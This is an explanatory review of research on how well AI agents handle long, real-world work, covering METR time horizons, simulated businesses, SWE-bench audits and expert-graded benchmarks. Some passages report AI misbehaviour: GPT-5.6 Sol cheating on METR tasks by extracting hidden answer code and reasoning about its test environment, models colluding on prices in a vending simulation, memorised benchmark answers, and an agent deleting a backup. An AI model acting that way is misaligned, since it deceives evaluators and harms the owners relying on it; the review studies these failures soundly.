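Some models' scores also varied greatly between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on an easy picture version of the search, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs, so its average is a poor predictor of its next score.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted card sorting to a more work-like task, in which agents handled 90 turns of simulated scheduling requests using three groups of equivalent tools. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and which one did changed without warning. Agents could detect the change only from whether their calls succeeded. When the change was to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro 66%, MiMo v2.5 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 39%.

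GPT-5.5 did well by trying several tools at once. Only a quarter of its calls in this period went to the group of tools that worked, and it called all three groups in about half of the turns. This is sensible if calls are free but wasteful if they cost money. When Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's score for keeping to the working group rose from 0.14 to 0.86. GPT-5.5 could evidently follow the reliable tool but tended to spread its calls. The instruction barely helped MiMo and Gemini.

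### Google DeepMind's framework and a single score for general intelligence

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework for making cognitive tests of AI more systematic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The framework divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

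Evaluators would first test a system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions it could not have seen in training. Next, they would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. Finally, they would create a profile showing what share of these people the system outperformed on each faculty. The plan also includes independent checks and tasks in several formats, which should make it harder to mistake a problem with pictures for a problem of control.

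The researchers concede that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests. They expect a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings, but acknowledge that someone still has to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. The case of EVR, the accountant who could not hold a job after brain surgery despite test scores well above the median, is a reason for caution.

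Under the framework, evaluators must measure propensities, such as willingness to take risks, separately. Cognitive tests can help explain why a system failed, but according to the framework they are no substitute for trials on the workflows the system will handle, because those trials can inform the decision to deploy it. The framework also recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, although this can obscure which faculty a test measures. For example, a system that can search the web may pass a history test by looking up the answers instead of recalling them.

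Google DeepMind also sponsored a contest to fill some of the gaps. The blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Contestants had from March 17 to April 16 to design and submit tests, and the organisers scheduled the results for June 1. That is enough time to try a test on several models, but probably not to find out whether its scores predict success at real work.

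*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities to choose ten components, which are weighted equally and combined into a single score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with serious weaknesses in storing long-term memories.

The total score is useful for tracking progress but is a poor basis for certification. A system that could not store long-term memories might score 90%, yet be unable to run a shop where it had to remember last week's orders. A separate score for each faculty would at least show that it lacked long-term memory.

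Both schemes borrow their categories from human psychology, and Hou and colleagues tested whether such categories fit models. They grouped their 13 tasks under headings such as working memory and cognitive control. If the groups reflected real abilities in models, a model's scores on the other tasks in a group should help predict its score on a given task. The groups had no reliable advantage over random groups of the same sizes, so in this study a high score on one test of "control" was not especially informative about another. Most of the models did not reason before answering, and reasoning models might show a different structure.

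### Whether benchmark scores predict other results

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Their own cognitive tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 benchmarks, so the tests ranked models much as ordinary benchmarks do. But this correlation is based on only ten models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. Scores on the hard text version of card sorting correlated at only 0.24 with a task-switching benchmark, and the interval of about −0.46 to 0.76 is too wide to show whether the two are related.

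A general factor in models may not be the same kind of thing as *g* in people. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is often a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across models of different sizes even if they have nothing else in common. Kearns fitted a statistical model that accounts for size separately to results from a public leaderboard of open models. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on new benchmarks better than abilities estimated by an existing method that doesn't account for measurement error. Hou and colleagues also found that the main dimension shared by their models' scores was closely tied to scale.

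Progress over time has a similar effect. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but height is almost no help in guessing which of two ten-year-olds knows more words. Suppose a model's benchmark score is t + e and its result on long tasks is t + u, where t is the general progress made by its release date, and e and u are the model's particular strengths, unrelated to each other and each with variance 1. If t has variance s², the correlation between the two results is s²/(s² + 1). A set of models from several years might have s² = 9, which gives a correlation of 0.9. For models released in the same month, s² is close to 0, and so is the correlation.

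Analysts can adjust the correlation between benchmark scores and long-task results for release date. If the two correlate at 0.9 with each other, and each correlates at 0.9 with release date, the adjusted correlation is (0.9 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.47. The original 0.9 would still be useful for deciding whether to replace a three-year-old model, but a company choosing between current models needs the adjusted figure.

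Ye's four agents used models from about the same time, so general progress in models over time should have little effect on the comparison. Ye lists their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. In the period when a new tool group became reliable, the four models ranked in the same order by share of requests completed as by index score. The rank correlation between index score and how well the models kept to the working tools without special instructions was zero. Four models are far too few to establish either relationship, but the contrast suggests that benchmarks may be better at predicting whether an agent finishes its work than how efficiently it does so.

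*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging agent leaderboards by how well their rankings predict rankings on new tasks. One such measure comes from a competition on the AssetOpsBench benchmark, in which agents had to solve problems in maintaining industrial equipment. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report a rank correlation of −0.13 between public and hidden scores for carrying out the work, and conclude that the public scores do not predict hidden performance.

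This correlation covers only 13 of the competition's 149 registered teams. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so the public scores could have been misleading, useless or moderately informative. Each score also came from only 11 scenarios. One team solved eight in the public test (73%) and five in the hidden test (45%). If an agent has a 55% chance of solving each scenario, its score has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points from luck alone.

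Every team also had to use the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, and could change only the surrounding instructions and software. This removes most of the differences in capability that usually make benchmark scores correlate. The result therefore shows how little a small public test can help in choosing between similar agents, but not how well public scores would predict hidden ones across different models.

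In a separate part of the competition, 20 teams improved how their agents planned the work, and the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69. But the average score fell from 54% on the public scenarios to 43% on the hidden ones, which involved unfamiliar kinds of equipment. The organisers had also picked each team's best public attempt, so some of the fall was probably due to luck in those attempts. An owner could have used the public planning scores to find the better teams, but would have overestimated how well they would do on the hidden scenarios.

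## Experiments with long simulated tasks

To find out why an agent that does well on short tests fails at a long task, researchers lengthen a task while keeping everything else the same, or let an agent run the same simulated business several times and record where it goes wrong. Correlations between benchmarks can't show the reason for these failures.

The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The agent then finishes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ, so the longest task it can finish with probability s has this many steps:

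t = ln(s)/ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. This improvement would add less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short benchmarks can make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that models can finish is growing quickly.

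Small differences in accuracy per step greatly change how long a task an agent can complete, so a high score on a short test leaves that length very uncertain. If an agent answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 94.6% to 99.97%. Across that interval, the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success ranges from 12 steps to about 2,700. This range assumes that every step of the job is exactly like a test question, and real steps usually aren't.

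The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. An agent that gets 99% of steps right but notices and corrects nine in ten of its errors will last as long as one that gets 99.9% right and corrects none. A test of single steps doesn't measure this ability to notice and correct errors.

### Long tasks with nothing to decide

To test whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes carrying out a plan, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. The list contains all the knowledge the model needs, and each word it receives determines the next step.

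The experiment tested seven open models that answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Poor judgment can't explain these errors, because the task didn't require any judgment. An agent that fails at a long task may therefore have just made a slip, in which case the failure isn't evidence about its priorities.

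The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, whereas the formula assumes that p stays constant. Either the growing length of the text or the models' own earlier errors could have caused this. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's previous answers so that it contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the record was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate after a long, correct record but still got worse after a record full of mistakes. Hu and Lewis had seen a similar effect when they inserted wrong answers into the record of a model doing a memory task.

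Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, apparently because they worked out each turn without referring back to those answers. Deleting old turns helped the models that did not reason, but would work badly for a shopkeeping agent that needs last week's orders. Telling models to recheck the total at each turn did not solve the problem, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

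It is less clear how much this matters in realistic work. The researchers read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved an agent building on its own mistakes, but they warn that such judgments are subjective.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all three, but an 18-fold difference between leading models of the same year shows how much a test of short problems can miss. The researchers consider success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

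### Measuring length in human time

Most work doesn't divide into equal steps, so time horizons are measured in human working time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and for most tasks the human time is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

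The professionals who provide the timings are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. In 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and began to warn that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the tasks in its original suite took people between one second and 16 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, few tasks are hard enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%.

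METR released an update in November 2026 with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

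Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is closer to practical judgment than fixing a program is. But it also takes specialist knowledge, so some of these failures may not be failures of judgment.

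Kwa and colleagues had already tried to estimate how much their tasks differed from ordinary work. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes and a changing environment, and gave a task one point for each. Agents did worse on messier tasks. No task scored above 8, so the study could not measure how agents perform on the messiest work. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work because they are self-contained and a program can score them.

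Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in practice. Naam relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models complete much shorter tasks. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. This is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast real work. However, company data also depend on which tasks employees give the models. If employees give better models harder tasks, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models improve.

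### Why the 80% horizon is so short

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which can be used to check the simple model of independent errors. In that model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon, whatever the accuracy per step. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. It was 27 minutes, about 0.09 of its 50% horizon.

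One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of a fatal error at each step and the other half carry a 0.01% risk. An agent would succeed at 80% of 50-step tasks and 50% of 338-step tasks, so its 80% horizon would be about 0.15 times its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter because the agent fails at some of the risky tasks even when they are short, and the 50% horizon is longer because it succeeds at most of the safe tasks even when they are long.

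In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the time people need determined how difficult a task is for GPT-5, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results, because its 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, falls within this range.

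The slope of the fitted curve reflects the same variation, but it can also reflect measurement problems. In Opus 4.5's curve, the odds of success fall by only a third each time the task doubles in length, while in the simple model they fall by more than half. The flatter the curve, the further apart the two horizons are. Errors in the human timings flatten it because they place some tasks at the wrong length. So do failures on short tasks that have nothing to do with length, such as those caused by a faulty scoring program. In March 2026, after METR published these figures for Opus 4.5, it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that can limit the steepness of a fitted curve. The two horizons alone can't show how much of the gap each of these causes explains.

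The gap matters for certification. An owner who needs an agent to succeed 95% of the time might apply the simple model to the 50% horizon of nearly five hours and conclude that tasks of up to 21 minutes are safe. Extending the fitted curve instead gives less than two minutes, though that figure is rough because it assumes the curve has the right shape far from the 50% point. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and any broken tasks would distort the result.

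However, if an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, it may be much more reliable on other tasks than its horizon suggests. An owner would learn more from having the agent attempt the actual task twenty times than from knowing its horizon to the minute.

### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has three possible time horizons. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

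| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out these attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval for that method is so wide.

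Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for breaking the rules. An owner needs to know both what the agent can do and whether it will keep to the rules when breaking them is easier, but a single time horizon doesn't separate the two. The cheating rate also depends on the wording of the instructions, so it might be quite different in another company's software.

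GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was a failure of practical judgment in the sense used here, since it involved deciding which rules apply. METR detected the problem through a test of long tasks, but only because its staff examined suspicious attempts as well as the scores.

### Running a simulated business

METR's tasks state what the agent should achieve. In a simulated business, the agent must also decide what to do first and what to leave alone. In one such simulation, Andon Labs' original Vending-Bench, even the best model sometimes lost money.

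*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a longer and harsher successor, which simulates a full year in which the agent exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent can see only a limited part of this history at once, but has tools for notes and reminders. Some suppliers demand unreasonable prices or switch the goods, deliveries come late and customers ask for refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's main score is its average result over five runs, so it can hide a bad run, as in the original.

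Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year in the new version. That is a more useful standard than the single human attempt in the original.

The newest results come from a competitive version, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't comparable with the $63,000, because the rivals were competing for the same customers. The models began to coordinate their prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

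Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States, so a real owner could face prosecution for a strategy that raises the score. A final balance can measure commercial skill without showing whether the agent noticed that a law applied.

### A year as head of a start-up

In Vending-Bench, an agent that sets a bad price sees its sales fall the next day. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) was designed so that the consequences of a decision take longer to appear. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, with $200,000, eight employees and six clients. It chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and moves the clock forward. Repeated work for the same client builds trust, which can halve the work that later contracts require.

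About a third of the clients are adversarial. Once the agent accepts a contract from one of them, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. These clients offer high pay, so the agent can't recognise them by price and has to identify them from its failed contracts. The agent sees only the last 20 turns of its history, but it can write notes that stay in view all year.

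He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Seven of the 12 finished with an average below the initial $200,000. The researchers note that some of these models score similarly on standard benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came tenth, behind two of the company's lighter models, and went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

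The strongest predictor of success was how much a model used its notes. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between notes per 100 turns and final funds was about 0.66, though with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more notes than all but two other models but went bankrupt twice. More capable models may also take more notes without succeeding because of them. To test this, researchers could take the notes away from a successful model and see whether it starts to fail.

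Fourteen of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy, and failure to detect adversarial clients accounted for 47% of those bankruptcies, or six or seven runs. The problem extended well beyond those runs. Half of the models accepted contracts from adversarial clients more often than random choice would have, and in two-thirds of the runs the notes never listed a client to avoid. The instructions told every model that some clients were unreliable and to check their history. In a real business, an agent might have to suspect this without being told.

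Some models worked out the right rule and then broke it. On its seventh turn in one run, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it should take one contract at a time and check that each was feasible. On the eighth, it accepted four without inspecting any. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of money left. Later, with six days of money left, it took a contract from a client whose contracts it had never completed successfully. Even Opus 4.6 once accepted work from a client it had blacklisted.

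He and colleagues call this a gap between reasoning and execution. It resembles the behavior of patients with frontal lobe damage who can describe a sensible plan but don't follow it, although the causes may be unrelated. Another possible explanation in Sonnet's case is that it was obeying the models' instructions to run several contracts at once when possible, which contradicted its own rule.

Gemini 3 Flash's runs show that a good financial result can hide poor decisions. The model wrote about two notes per run and repeated the same four commands every turn, assigning all eight employees to each new contract. It accepted 12 adversarial contracts and failed all of them, but it never went bankrupt and nearly doubled its money because it completed enough other work to cover the losses. An owner who looked only at the balance would not notice the problem unless the market had more adversarial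 clients.

The results also depend on the software around the model. In a test that let four models see 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled, but GPT-5.4 completed far fewer contracts.

### Where long runs break down

YC-Bench tests only one task length, so it can't show how performance changes as a task gets longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark for studying this. It extends tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one.

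GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet held up fairly well after small extensions and then deteriorated sharply. The sharp decline came earlier in tasks involving websites and robots than in those involving operating systems and databases. Under the simple model, which assumes a constant error rate, success would fall fastest at the start. The difference suggests that longer tasks introduce new kinds of failure, but it doesn't prove this, because each extension could add a different number of steps, and a large enough addition would produce a sharp drop even if the error rate stayed constant.

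Planning errors were among the most common failures. One database agent deleted the backup before it finished moving the data. Other agents stopped following constraints that were still in their context. One shopping agent filtered for new products, as instructed, and much later put a renewed one in the basket.

A language model classified most of these failures. The researchers compared its labels with one person's on 40 failed runs and found strong agreement (0.84), but agreement between two human experts was lower (0.61). Because the categories are hard to tell apart, the exact share of each type of failure is uncertain.

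*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and reached a similar conclusion about planning. In one study it describes, GPT-4 planned trips that had to meet many conditions. It often met individual conditions, but only 0.6% of its plans met all of them. GPT-4 is an old model, and later systems reached about 65% with separate programs checking the plans. The gain suggests that an agent's software can do some of the checking that the model fails to do.

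Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, examined a more basic requirement, whether a model can keep its place. They gave open models long documents in which every line needed the same simple operation, such as adding a few numbers or sorting a short list. As the combined length of input and output grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), average accuracy across seven models fell by 63%. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% of items correct to 55%.

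The models could apparently still perform the operation, because in the sorting task they often produced a correctly sorted list that was not the list on that line. Sorting accuracy fell much further when the lines had no identifying numbers, so an owner can reduce such errors by numbering the records and splitting the work into smaller batches.

At the greatest length, where each document had hundreds or thousands of items, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 240 documents (17%) without an error. If errors were spread evenly and independently, a model would need about 99.6% accuracy per item to complete 17% of 500-item documents without an error, but DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 55%. Its errors must therefore have been concentrated in some documents, just as GPT-5's failures were in some of METR's tasks.

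These models were told not to reason, and the task did not involve planning or recovering from mistakes, so the results may not apply to agents that reason and check their work. Willette and colleagues also left out closed commercial models, which often refused, stopped early or asked for clarification. An automatic scorer would count all three as failures, but asking about a tedious and oddly specified job might have been good judgment.

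### How many simulated years an owner would need

Simulations have two advantages over observing real work. Researchers can change one thing at a time to find out what causes a failure, as Sinha and colleagues did when they planted errors in a model's record. They can also repeat the same simulated year as often as their budget allows.

Few studies repeat a long simulated task often enough to certify anything. Opus 4.6 avoided bankruptcy in all three of its one-year YC-Bench runs, but an agent that goes bankrupt 60% of the time would still survive three in a row about 6% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a bankruptcy. At about $86 per run, that would cost around $5,000. This is expensive for a benchmark with 12 models, but a company about to give an agent a $200,000 budget could easily afford it.

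Success in YC-Bench would certify an agent's judgment only within the simulation. Its designers chose every obstacle, and YC-Bench lists the absence of random outside events among its limitations. Even a much longer simulation would not show what the agent does when a supplier's factory burns down or a client sues, unless someone had programmed those events.

A model may behave differently if it recognises that nobody loses anything when a simulated company fails. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. An agent that takes a reckless contract in a simulation might be more careful with real money, or one that behaves well in a test might be less careful afterwards. More simulated runs can't show which is true, because the agent could recognise those as simulations too.

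Andon Labs has run both simulated and real shops. It wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents in real businesses handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and "general judgment".

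## Expert review of work done by AI agents

A program scores most benchmarks, including the simulated businesses. In real work, a person such as a client, an editor or a senior colleague usually decides whether to accept the result, so researchers have asked people in that position to judge what agents produce.

### What software maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was at the time, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. The patch passes if the problem is gone and the features covered by the tests still work.

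In a real project, a patch that passes the automatic tests must still be read and approved by a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code. In March 2026, METR published a comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that GPT-5 and four versions of Claude had written for 95 problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

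METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally do this work, but without their usual automatic checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches for these problems that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They still thought about 85% of the patches were at least four-fifths of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches.

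METR used the 68% to adjust the models' results. If a model's patches pass the tests on 58% of problems and maintainers would merge 23%, roughly the study's averages, the raw gap is 35 percentage points. But maintainers turn down about a third of human patches that were good enough to merge, so METR divides 23% by 0.68, which gives 34%. This reduces the gap to 24 points, METR's main result.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty. In the example above, baselines at the two ends of that interval would give gaps of about 15 and 29 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that it exists is good.

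Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem properly, even though they had passed the tests. Others solved it but broke something else, were too long-winded, or didn't follow the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

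The models' merge rate also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so this is weak evidence of a widening gap. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test scores.

METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the rejections. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so these were not extended tasks. But METR suggests the gap makes it slightly less surprising that developers in its earlier trial worked more slowly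 with AI.

### Tests that reject correct work

An automatic test can also fail a patch that a maintainer would accept. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true share with a valid patch could be as high as about 19%.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI chose these problems because they were more likely to be flawed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

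In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that the problem didn't require. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description left out. In one case, the human patch fixed three separate faults, and the description covered only one of them, but the tests checked for all three.

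The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark if all the others are sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

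Models can pass flawed tests if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore come from better memorization of the answers instead of better engineering.

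OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

Some tests in SWE-bench Pro would pass an incomplete fix, which the engineers identified as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

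A test that rejects some good patches and accepts some bad ones can still produce an average score that is about right. But the errors don't cancel out for someone who has to rely on a particular patch, because a wrong rejection loses the owner useful code, while a wrong acceptance may put a fault into the product.

### Experts judge paid work

Many kinds of work have no test program. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid work. Professionals wrote or supplied the tasks in all three.

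*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment and writing an investigator's report on an insurance claim. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, although the style sometimes gave it away. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was judged at least as good. Claude Opus 4.1 initially had the highest score, 47.6%. Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, so a single verdict is not very reliable.

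GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons with professionals, but that figure doesn't measure how bad the losing work was. When experts rated the losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. At those rates, roughly one in every 55 pieces of GPT-5's work would be catastrophic. Nobody rated the professionals' work in the same way, so we can't tell whether they made such mistakes less often.

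Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time an expert would save by trying GPT-5 first, checking its work and redoing the task if the result wasn't good enough. A professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check the model's version, which took about 4.5 minutes to produce. With a success rate of 39%, the expected time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

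Trying the model first, checking its work and redoing the failures makes the expert about 1.12 times as fast. Without checking or redoing, the model would be about 90 times as fast as the expert. With checking, trying the model saves time whenever it succeeds more than about 28% of the time, a success rate far too low for unsupervised work. The calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes and assumes that the expert notices every bad result.

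*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on Upwork. The projects include product animations, architectural designs and music, and took people an average of 29 hours. Three evaluators compared each AI result with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

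Of the AI results, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. The failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of results would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve and their results become harder to judge.

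Some of these failures may have come from the agents' limited time and tools. Brand and Burnham report that agents originally had one hour per project, few of the relevant programs, and Linux computers that could not run software such as Photoshop. The organisers later gave agents more time and software, but the best score was still only 4%.

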